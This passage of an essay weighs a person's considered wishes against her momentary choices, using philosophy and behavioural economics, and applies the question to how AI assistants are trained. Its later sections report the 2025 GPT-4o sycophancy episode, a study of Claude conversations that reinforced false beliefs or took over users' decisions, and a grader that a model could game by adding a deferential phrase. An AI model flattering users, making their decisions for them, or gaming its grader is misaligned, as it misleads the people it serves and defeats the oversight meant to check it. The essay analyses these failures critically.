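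Ruth can overstate her good intentions in a budget or a comparison without consequences, but she has to live with a binding choice made in advance. On Sunday, she could choose between two plans for Tuesday, knowing that the assistant will carry out the one she picks, perhaps by blocking the series until nine. If she wants Spanish only in theory, she now has a reason to admit it.

To keep costs down, researchers often carry out just one of a person's choices, drawn at random. Reddinger (2025) found that this method understates temptation. Workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days in advance and again just before the work began. They favoured their immediate comfort far more when the choice was certain to be carried out. An assistant that only sometimes acted on Ruth's choices would therefore underestimate how much she changes her mind when the evening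 comes.

A refusal to accept limits is harder to interpret. Gibson, an economist at Williams College, ran an experiment with real work and found that temptation couldn't be the only reason people abandoned their plans. The results were also consistent with optimism, which would explain why few people accept limits on themselves. If Ruth turns down a limit, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she is happy with her evenings. Gibson's results suggest that it could show her how her last few plans turned out and then ask again.

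Asking Ruth the same question on Sunday and again at eight on Tuesday would also help. If she gives the same answer both times, the assistant can be fairly confident of it. If she picks Spanish on Sunday and the series on Tuesday, she may have given in to temptation or had an unexpectedly terrible day at work. The assistant should then ask her what changed.

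## Does a considered wish have more authority than a choice?

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth what changed between Sunday and Tuesday, and she answers honestly that she was tired and wanted to watch the series, but still thinks Spanish would have been a better use of the evening. Her answer explains the conflict but doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow her choice or her wish. Philosophers and economists have argued about this question for decades, mostly using cases with higher stakes.

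Take Nadia, a nursing assistant with a six-year-old son. For a year she has said that she wants to work less and keep her Saturdays for him. But when her manager phones on a Thursday to offer an extra Saturday shift, she nearly always accepts. She could afford to turn most of the shifts down, and nobody has threatened her for refusing.

What would be good for Nadia and what anyone else should do about it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A person can consistently believe that Nadia would be better off at home and that nobody, including her manager, her sister or an assistant that handles her calendar, should turn down a shift for her.

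### Wanting to want something else

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the shift. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

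Frankfurt compared drug addicts who have the same craving and give in to it equally often. One hates the craving and wishes he didn't act on it, while another is glad to have it. A log of their behaviour would look the same, but Frankfurt thought only the first is acting against his own will, because he rejects the desire he acts on.

Nadia is like the reluctant addict if she wishes that her manager's calls didn't sway her. Wanting her Saturdays free isn't enough, because that is a first-order desire and may be no more truly hers than a stronger desire that overrides it.

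The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so its authority must come from something else. Nadia might also wish she felt less guilty about working, and that second-order desire would favor the shifts. Scanlon, another philosopher, notes that Frankfurt's later articles address such conflicts by asking which desire the person identifies with wholeheartedly. That would settle the matter for someone who is wholehearted, but a person who has done the opposite of what she says for a year may well have conflicting desires at every level.

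Frankfurt was also explaining what makes a will free, which is different from what makes a life go well. If Nadia has the facts wrong, she could wholeheartedly want something that is bad for her.

### What a better-informed Nadia would want

Informed-desire theories are meant to correct for mistaken beliefs. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asks which of a person's desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant information. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead imagines an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and situation would want him to want clear liquids.

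On this view, something is good for a person if her fully informed self would want her to want it, were that self in her actual position. Railton asks what this adviser would want for the person because what it wants for itself may be quite different. An all-knowing Nadia would have no use for more information, though the real Nadia might need it badly. Railton also holds that the adviser's opinion doesn't make anything good. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about him that the adviser would go by.

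A better-informed Nadia would know whether her manager minds a refusal, what the extra money will pay for, and how the tenth Saturday at home would feel. She might choose the shifts. Nadia imagines spending Saturdays with her son, but he might rather play with the children next door.

Informed-desire theories therefore give weight to Nadia's stated ideal only if she had more of the facts in mind when she formed it than when she answered the phone. This is often true, since she has longer to think on a Sunday, but she may forget then about a car repair that she remembers on Thursday.

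Railton's account does suggest a test. He describes a second traveller, Tad, who has the same illness as Lonnie but wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Acting on a want that matches one's interests tends to bring some satisfaction, so Nadia could learn something by keeping four Saturdays free and seeing whether she finds them satisfying.

### Could there be such an adviser?

Norlin (1995) reviews two objections by the philosopher Connie Rosati. The first is that a person may not care about what her informed self cares about. For example, her informed self would need to feel empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends. If the person has no empathy, her informed self's wishes may not matter to her, and it is unclear why they should define her good.

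Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Two very different lives would give the person different sensibilities. An adviser able to appreciate both from the inside would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that the problem also affects how the adviser learns. What a life is like can depend on never having known the alternatives. An adviser that tried out Nadia's possible lives one after another would carry memories of the earlier ones into the later ones. If it forgot each life before starting the next, it would still have to recover all those memories at the end and compare them from some point of view.

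Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove the adviser is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to accounts that require complete information. They might not apply to an account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

The more modest version is enough for Nadia's Saturdays. She would be much the same person whether she worked two of them a month or none, so an adviser could compare the two without having to become a different person for each. The objections matter more if she is considering leaving nursing for ten years to raise a family, which could change what she values. Even then, she would have to decide how much the adviser's opinion counts. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people can give the attitudes of such imaginary beings different degrees of authority, and that they cannot forever aim to copy an idealized self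 but "must actively create" themselves.

### The case for taking choices at face value

Economists have mostly avoided imaginary advisers by starting from what people choose. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) lists the premises behind this practice: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern her judgments, and those preferences guide her choices. If all three are true, economists can replace the hard moral question of whether the shift makes Nadia better off with the factual question of whether she would choose it.

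Consumer sovereignty is the related idea that people's own choices should determine what an economy provides, rather than an official's opinion of what is good for them. Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to people's judgments. Nadia's life is hers, so her views about it come first, and only she has direct access to how it feels. Choices also require people to give something up, as Nadia gives up a Saturday when she takes a shift, whereas she can say she would like to work less without giving up anything.

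Bernheim doubts the traditional premise that people carry a complete set of preferences in their heads. He thinks they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to, and that the weights vary with the circumstances. But he still wants to defer to people's choices, except where they misunderstand what they are choosing.

Bernheim's example is Norma, who picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears. She has made a mistake about the boxes, but not about how much she likes bananas. He argues that behavioural economics has shown only the first kind of mistake. If Norma knows exactly what apples and pears are like and picks apples, an expert who thinks she likes apples too much is just expressing a different opinion about the good life.

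Nadia's choice would therefore deserve no deference if she took shifts because she wrongly believed that she would lose future work if she refused. If she understands what she is getting and giving up, Bernheim would defer to her choice, even though she makes it on the phone in ten seconds.

Another argument for relying on choices is that people express ideals partly to look good to others. Few parents would tell a colleague that they prefer working on the ward to spending Saturday with their child. Bernheim similarly argues that answering a well-being survey means choosing words, and that a person's reasons for choosing them are unclear.

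But choices can also be for show. When Nadia says yes in front of her manager, she may want to look like someone the team can rely on. She has no audience when she lies awake on Friday night wishing she had said no. How far a wish or a choice is for show depends on who is watching, so the argument is a reason to collect both kinds of evidence in private.

Bernheim also shows that the contrast between wishes and choices is less sharp than it seems. Suppose Norma drinks wine at a party and says she wishes she could stop drinking so much. If she means it, she would choose soda if she could commit herself in advance. The conflict is then between two choices, one made in advance and one made at the party. Nadia could show that she means it by asking her manager to take her off the list for Saturdays. If she never asks, even though it would take only one email, that is some evidence that her wish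 is weaker than it sounds.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a standard that gives some authority to both wishes and choices. A nudge steers people towards an option without forbidding the others, for example by making it the default. They argued that many nudges should aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

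Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, explains that this standard applies differently to three kinds of case. In one, people already have a clear preference and need help acting on it, like a heart patient who welcomes text reminders to take his pills. Nadia would be in this position if she accepted shifts only because she lost count of them, and a monthly total would help her.

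In other cases, people have a self-control problem and know it. Thaler and Sunstein describe such a person as both a planner and a doer, and a nudge strengthens the planner. If Nadia is annoyed with herself every time she gives in and accepts a shift over the phone, she would probably welcome a rule that shifts must be offered by email.

In the hardest cases, the nudge itself creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching, but she would have liked the expensive plan just as much if her employer had enrolled her in that one. Similarly, Nadia might be content with a rota that included Saturdays unless she opted out, and equally content with one that left them free. She would then approve, by her own judgment, of whichever rota she got.

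Sunstein admits that the standard can't be used to choose between the two plans for Mary, and that somebody would have to look directly at her welfare. But he thinks it still rules some options out. If Mary disliked the plan she got, the nudge would have failed.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

To call Nadia's acceptance of a shift a mistake, we need some idea of what she would have chosen without the mistake. Economists usually work this out by taking a person's inconsistent choices, removing the effects of inattention, ignorance, poor reasoning and weak self-control, and treating what is left as her true preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say they think this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

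"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes Joe, who takes whichever food is at the front of a cafeteria counter, cake or fruit. It compares him with a SuperReasoner, who has unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control but is otherwise the same as Joe. The SuperReasoner knows how good the cake will taste and what the fruit will do for his health, but he may find that these facts don't settle how much pleasure is worth how much health. He also feels Joe's inclination towards the food at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. His choices may therefore still depend on where the food is placed, in which case there would be no hidden preference for a planner to discover.

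The argument also applies to choices made in advance. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than when they chose just after lunch. Being full affects judgment too, so somebody planning after a meal doesn't see her real preferences without distortion. Similarly, Nadia makes her Sunday plans when she is rested and her son is beside her on the sofa, and both may affect what she wants.

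Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as when people pay one energy supplier more than another would charge them for exactly the same electricity. Everyone agrees that a lower price for the same thing is better, but there is no agreed ranking of a Saturday's pay and a Saturday at the park.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that preference purification doesn't need an inner agent because it can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and not how well she reasons. Nadia's attitudes would fit together badly if she intended both to keep Saturdays free and to accept the next offer, and knew that she couldn't do both. We can see this without supposing that a wiser Nadia lives inside her. But she could resolve the inconsistency by giving up either intention, so it doesn't by itself show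 which one is the mistake.

In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) raises the same problem in reply to Sunstein. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses the benefits, but would have declined if she had stressed the risks. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden points out that Thomas might read a website about the risks just before the operation and wish he had refused. Since Thomas's judgment varies with the context, it can't determine which context he should judge from.

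Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people would acknowledge having self-control problems. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 percent said they had some self-control issue. Sugden replies that the question counted any issue, however small, and began by telling respondents that many people believe they have one. He would rather count the people who adopt ways to restrain themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, which had a button that let people lock themselves out of their accounts. About 3,000 accounts were being locked this way each week, or one in 900.

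The phone experiment is the kind of test Sugden wants, and it favours Sunstein, since most people who could set limits on themselves did so. But the researchers' encouragement was itself a nudge, and few participants had used such limits beforehand.

Infante and colleagues make a strong case that some conflicts have no right answer for an observer to find, but they don't show that every conflict is like this. If Nadia wants free Saturdays whether it is Sunday or Wednesday, and whether she is short of money or has just been paid, and changes her mind only while her manager is on the phone, her wish depends much less on context than her choice does. That makes the wish better evidence of what she values. If she wants free Saturdays only when she is tired of work, and wants the shifts only when she is bored at home, neither preference has a better claim to be the real one.

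### Throwing out only the suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the standard without assuming that choices are consistent. They call x unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where her choices conflict, the rule does not rank the options. They prove that, under weak assumptions, this rule never ranks options in a circle, and that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

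Suppose when Nadia plans a week ahead, she would take a Saturday shift only if it paid at least $180, but when her manager phones, she would take it for $100.

| Pay for the shift | Choice a week ahead | Choice on the phone | Better for Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | Home | Home | Home |
| $140 | Home | Shift | No ranking |
| $200 | Shift | Shift | Shift |

An economist can conclude from this that a free Saturday is worth between $100 and $180 to her. A shift paying $90 would therefore make her worse off, whichever of her choices one trusts. But if most of her shifts pay $140, the method can't determine whether working them makes her better or worse off.

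Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing the range by discarding suspect choices, but the result depends on which ones the economist discards. If the economist discards her choices on the phone, a free Saturday is worth $180 and the $140 shift is bad for her. If the economist instead discards her choices a week ahead, perhaps because she had forgotten a bill, the Saturday is worth $100 and the same shift is good for her.

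As Infante and colleagues describe the proposal, a choice is suspect if the circumstances impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she wants. Inattention and confusion are fairly easy to check. But we can say that the phone call stops Nadia from doing what she wants only if we have already decided that she wants to stay at home. Bernheim's later standard avoids this problem by discarding a choice only if it rests on a misunderstanding. He accepts that this leaves some questions about a person's welfare open.

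### What if only feelings count?

Experienced utility might seem to avoid the dispute, because Nadia's wishes and choices are judgments about her life, while her feelings are part of it. A wish can be vain and a choice hasty, but if she spends a Saturday miserable, nothing she says about it changes that. Kahneman and colleagues' example of the amnesiac with the faulty toaster shows that a person can suffer a harm that none of his choices reveal.

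Bernheim objects that ratings of separate moments don't show how a person would weigh those moments against each other. Nadia may accept a dull Saturday now for a closer relationship with her son when he is fifteen. The researcher, not Nadia, decides that every moment counts equally, and the total of the ratings matters only if feelings are the right standard.

Robert Nozick challenged that standard in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as though they are.

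A smaller machine could give Nadia the experience of an afternoon at the park while her son spent it happily with a babysitter. She would surely turn it down, because she wants to be with him. If she enjoyed her shifts on the ward more than the park, the shifts would score higher on a measure of her feelings, but that measure would leave out the reason for her wish.

Nozick's example makes it hard to believe that only feelings matter to what is good for someone. It doesn't prove that feelings never settle the question, because some of the reluctance to plug in may come from distrust of the machine or attachment to one's present life. Feelings can still give someone reason to revise a wish. If Nadia kept her Saturdays free for a year and she and her son were unhappy on most of them, she would have a good reason to reconsider her wish.

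### When the choice changes the chooser

Nadia may also come to want different things. Bricker (1980) points out in *Prudence* that people's values change throughout their lives, so a person's idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with her idea of it at another.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears he will lose his ideals with age. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. When he does beg her, at fifty, it isn't obvious whether she should follow his earlier request or his later one.

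Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers a related problem, in which the life a person chooses determines what she will prefer. In one of his examples, someone would prefer to be single if he married and to be married if he stayed single. Nadia's Saturdays could be like this. The numbers below show how much she would like each life, depending on which one she was leading.

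| | Life with Saturday shifts | Life with Saturdays at home |
|---|---|---|
| If she works Saturdays | 3 | 7 |
| If she stays at home | 6 | 5 |

Nadia prefers whichever life she isn't leading. Bykvist's solution is to count only what she would think of each life while leading it. She would rate life at home 5 and the other life 3, so by this measure she is better off at home. The 7 doesn't count, because she would give it to a life she wasn't leading.

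Here Bykvist's rule agrees with Nadia's wish, but it wouldn't if the 5 were a 2. She would then be better off working the shifts, even though she would keep wishing for free Saturdays while she did. An ideal is therefore weak evidence about a life the person has never tried. Hindsight judgments come from someone who has lived that life, though regrets may change with time.

Bykvist notes that some wishes matter only while the person still has them. A wish to go to a concert, for example, loses its point if the person stops caring for the music. Ideals usually don't work this way. A person who wants to be honest wants to be honest even if she stops caring about honesty. If Nadia thinks a good mother is there for her child, she won't be reassured to learn that after five more years of shifts she would no longer mind being away.

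Bykvist's deliberately simple model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout any one life, so it can't settle the argument between the nobleman and his older self. It also requires Nadia's 3 and 5 to be on the same scale, although they belong to two versions of her who might use the numbers differently. Bykvist thinks such comparisons make sense because people make them all the time, as when they say that one person loves her partner more than another loves hers.

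### Wishes shaped by hardship and pressure

A person might like the life she leads only because she has given up hope of any other. Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was troubled that the change happens without the fox noticing. He would have objected much less if the fox had deliberately trained himself to enjoy other fruit.

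Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), wrote about Jayamma, who had carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for most of her life. Women there earned less than men and never moved up to better-paid work. Jayamma didn't protest, because she saw this as how things were. Her choices would show that she was willing to carry bricks for low wages, and her stated wishes wouldn't have shown much more.

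Adaptation could distort Nadia's choices. If she spent her twenties in jobs where anyone who refused a shift soon stopped getting calls, she may be so used to saying yes that she no longer considers refusing, though her present manager might not mind. Her log would then show the effects of jobs she left years ago.

Pressure could also distort her wish. Her mother and the parents at the school gate may have taught her that a good mother is at home on Saturdays, a standard they wouldn't apply to her son's father. She may enjoy her work and feel that she shouldn't. One partial test, in the spirit of Brandt, is whether she would keep the wish if she saw clearly where it came from. But almost every wish comes from somewhere, and people who think hard about the values their parents taught them still keep many of them.

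Approval after the fact can mislead in the same way. Sunstein concedes that there may be little comfort in a nudge that makes people better off in their own judgment by changing that judgment. He recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother.

Nussbaum responded by no longer relying on preferences alone. She drew up a list of things every person should be able to do, and left people free to decide whether to do them. For Nadia, the important thing would be whether she could turn down a shift without risking her livelihood, not how often she did. If she can't, her continuing to say yes is weaker evidence of what she wants, and nobody should infer much from it.

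### What another person may do about it

Even someone who was sure that the free Saturdays were better for Nadia might have no right to impose them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds a similar view. Infante and colleagues report that he accepts purified preferences as a measure of welfare but has serious doubts about nudging. He and Welch argue that using flaws in people's decision-making to steer them, unlike rational persuasion, reduces their control over their own choices, even when it benefits them.

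Sunstein is more accepting of paternalism if it concerns means and not ends. He compares a nudge to a GPS device, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets the driver pick the destination. Sugden replies that if following directions counts as paternalism, so does hiring a mechanic, and the word no longer means much. The comparison has a further problem in Nadia's case, because she has given two destinations, and an assistant that steered her toward Saturdays at home would be choosing between them for her.

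Others can do a good deal without making that choice. Nadia's sister or an assistant could tell her that she has worked nine of the last twelve Saturdays and ask whether she is happy with that. They could remind her on Thursday of what she said on Sunday, or correct a false belief, for example by finding out whether anyone at the hospital has ever lost future work by refusing shifts. Each of these gives her a better basis for deciding, and she can ignore all of them.

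Turning down a shift without asking Nadia is different, even if she would have been glad of it. An outsider has only her words and behaviour to go on and can't consult her fully informed self. Outsiders also have their own interests. Her manager, for example, needs to fill the rota and could easily persuade himself that she loves the work. Nadia also has a stake in running her own life, even when she runs it badly.

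For these reasons, Nadia's considered wish should usually count for more than her choice as evidence of what is good for her, provided that she keeps having the wish and would still have it if she knew the relevant facts. But her choice should usually decide what happens. An adviser who accepts this can argue for the Saturdays and still leave her free to take the shift.

Nadia may think that she would enjoy the shifts more but owes the time to her son, in which case her wish isn't about her own good. Urging her to stay at home for his sake isn't paternalistic towards her, since the reason concerns another person. Measuring her well-being wouldn't settle the matter.

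What counts as interference changes if Nadia asks for more than advice. If she tells the assistant on Sunday to refuse all Saturday shifts for the next three months, it is following her choice when it refuses one. But if she tells it on Thursday to accept a shift after all, it has two conflicting instructions from her. She may be giving in to pressure, or her boiler may have broken since Sunday and she needs money to fix it.

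If Nadia said nothing on Sunday about changing her mind, the assistant should follow her later instruction, perhaps after an hour's delay and a reminder of the earlier one. She will bear the consequences, and she may know something she didn't know on Sunday. If she explicitly asked it not to let her back out, as Parfit's nobleman did, it has a reason to follow the Sunday instruction. That reason is stronger if the request covers one Saturday than if it covers the rest of her life, and it is outweighed if she can't pay for the boiler.

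## What are today's AI assistants trained toward?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a later instruction priority over an earlier one from the same person. If Nadia tells an assistant one thing on Sunday and the opposite on Thursday, it should follow the Thursday instruction, so she would get her shift. But Ruth gave no instruction when she asked at eight what to do with her evening, so the answer she gets depends on what training has rewarded.

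Companies that build AI assistants publish documents about how they want the assistants to behave. Training may use other signals, and the finished model may not behave as you would expect from either.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. This is a good standard for someone who wants to understand her lab results, one of OpenAI's examples. It is less useful for Ruth, who came for a suggestion and would get one whether the assistant picked the series or Spanish.

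OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits still measure engagement, but they are a better measure than minutes because people have some reason to stay away from a product that wastes their time. But the participants in the phone experiment kept opening apps they wanted to use less. Ruth might likewise return every night to an assistant that always approves of the series.

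OpenAI made a firmer commitment in September 2025, when it added a section called "No other objectives" to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarizes the section as an intention to optimize responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company can still value time that benefits the user, so somebody has to judge which time does, and the four records of Ruth's evenings conflict on that.

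Another section, "Respect real-world ties", dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. It has the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, so users and developers can't override it. An assistant that followed it wouldn't present itself as a substitute for Ruth's friend, but it might not suggest that Ruth call her. OpenAI's August 2026 revision mainly covered other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

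Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, comes closer to naming one of the four records. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company doesn't want Claude to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, or to try to increase engagement. It also says that when people rely on Claude, it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. That standard resembles the philosophers' informed preference.

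However, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to overrule people for their own good. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell says people like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic". She also says Claude can tell people things that are hard to hear, as long as it isn't harsh. Claude could therefore remind Ruth that she has skipped Spanish all week, then help her find the next episode if she still wants it.

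Both companies' aims rule out an assistant that keeps Ruth chatting until midnight just to keep her there. But training requires something that can be scored, and neither "user benefit" nor "endorse on reflection" is a measurement.

### From a document to a reward

OpenAI deliberately leaves the details of its training methods out of the Model Spec because, it says, they may change while the behaviour it wants stays the same. This makes the document easier to maintain, but readers can't learn from it how much weight a user's rating carries in training.

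Anthropic says that part of its method is to have Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) also reports both uses. For a question like Ruth's, Claude might write several replies and rank one that asks about her plans above one that flatters her. Training can then reward replies like the higher-ranked one.

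This method doesn't require asking Ruth anything. The target is a model's estimate of what a person like her would endorse, based on a document and on what the model has learned about people. The advantage is that her tiredness at eight o'clock doesn't affect the ranking. But if the model predicts that thoughtful people prefer languages to television, the assistant will recommend Spanish even to people who would, on reflection, have been content with the series.

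Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that companies also still rely heavily on human feedback, most of which records short-term preferences.

A thumbs-up is more like a choice than a stated ideal because of when the user gives it. Suppose Ruth types that she is too tired for Spanish, the assistant replies that she has earned a rest, and she taps the thumbs-up. Although she has to stop to rate the reply, she does so in the same mood in which she would start the series, before she knows how the evening will go. On Sunday, she might rate the same reply badly.

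Ruth's rating is in one respect weaker evidence than a choice, because a tap takes almost no time, while watching the series takes her an evening. She may also be rating the reply's kind tone rather than its advice.

Paid raters who compare pairs of responses don't share Ruth's tiredness or temptation, and they don't have to live with the advice. They usually know nothing about her beyond what she typed. They can judge whether a reply is clear and polite much more easily than whether she should call her friend.

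### How a flattering model got through

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, which shows how far training can depart from a published aim. The Model Spec then in force, dated two weeks earlier, already told models not to be sycophantic, that is, not to flatter people or agree with them to please them. OpenAI also listed pursuing the wrong objective among the main risks the document was meant to address.

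To see how the update's new reward from users' ratings could change the model's behaviour, suppose that training scores each reply by

total reward = primary reward + w × predicted rating

where w is the weight given to users' ratings. The numbers below are invented, since OpenAI's account of the update doesn't include the real ones.

| Reply to Ruth | Primary reward | Predicted rating | Total if w = 0.4 | Total if w = 0.6 |
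|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You've earned a rest" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| "Ten minutes of Spanish first?" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Once w passes 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher overall, even though the primary reward is still higher for the other reply. Because training applies the same weights to every conversation, a small increase in w can make a model more flattering on many subjects.

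OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. By its own account, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it had done well in a small trial with users. That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it rewarded the model for pleasing people at the time, much as the new training signal did.

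OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to The Verge. By August, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, not just whether they like a reply when they read it. The statement doesn't describe the new measures.

The update combined several changes, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions is better evidence of that effect, because the researchers varied the weight of a single signal and saw the model change. The ChatGPT case also shows that a company can make this mistake in a product used by hundreds of millions of people, even with a written rule against it.

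### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI now tests its models against the Model Spec with a set of sample conversations called Model Spec Evals. It found that compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules OpenAI wrote after training them.

OpenAI gives several reasons why models fall short. Training may lag behind a revision of the document, which usually describes behaviour the company expects to achieve within about three months. Training may also teach something that conflicts with the rules, and it can't cover every situation. Or a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. For instance, it might learn to mention Ruth's friend whenever Ruth sounds lonely, and fail to mention the friend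 when Ruth sounds cheerful but hasn't called her in months.

Anthropic similarly warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and says it will report the differences it finds.

These tests score what a model writes and don't measure how things turn out for the user, so an assistant could comply with every rule and still give Ruth advice she comes to regret.

### What people liked and what they regretted

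Sharma and colleagues looked for such regret in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see.

They studied conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really her own, or act against her values. They call these outcomes disempowerment. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for each outcome. For example, someone who asks an AI to write every message to her partner has handed over decisions that depend on her values, whether or not the messages turn out to suit her.

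The researchers used language models to read the conversations, in stages.

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with hardly any relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing that she regretted taking the advice.
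4. The larger model summarized what had happened, and the researchers grouped similar summaries so that they could study patterns without reading private conversations.

More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so the figure is impressive only if the test included many severe cases. The filter also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

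Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Questions about how to spend an evening are much closer to the relationship and lifestyle conversations.

The study's closest measure of regret is the share of conversations in which people had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that seemed to go against their values. That share was 0.018 percent, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. Typically, someone had sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. The researchers use phrases such as "It wasn't me" to illustrate these conversations.

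The true rate is probably much higher, because the method could find regret only if the person returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone whose message has just ended a relationship might do that. Ruth is much less likely to reopen a chat to complain about a third episode, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many people regret the evenings an assistant suggests.

Regret also misses people who never discover that anything went wrong. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still held the belief, so a training method based on hindsight would count their conversations as successes.

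Sharma and colleagues compared these patterns with users' approval in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The share was well below average when people had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief.

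People may like having decisions made for them until they see the results. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone from approval to regret. They also identified many of the bad outcomes by the user's complaints, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising.

The high ratings for conversations with mere potential are more informative. A developer who trained on them would reward Claude for taking over people's decisions. But nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that helped them decide for themselves, so the ratings don't prove that users preferred having Claude decide. People who want to be told what to do may also be right to want it. Sharma and colleagues accept that some people like to defer, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself.

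They then tested whether a reward model (which they call a preference model) had learned the same tendency. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over, such as ones in which the user asks what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. If the reward model gave higher scores to replies that took over, choosing the top-scoring reply from a larger and larger selection should have produced more of them, but the rate stayed about the same.

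This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, didn't make the problem noticeably worse, but it didn't reduce it either, although better replies were often available. The result suggests that a company can avoid some of the bias in raw ratings by also training on other data. But the conversations were artificial, and the researchers chose the ones most likely to cause trouble.

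Their automatic grader also had a weakness. It sometimes rated the same advice differently depending on whether the reply included a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained with such a grader could learn to add the phrase while still deciding for people.

### Assistants that act before anyone asks

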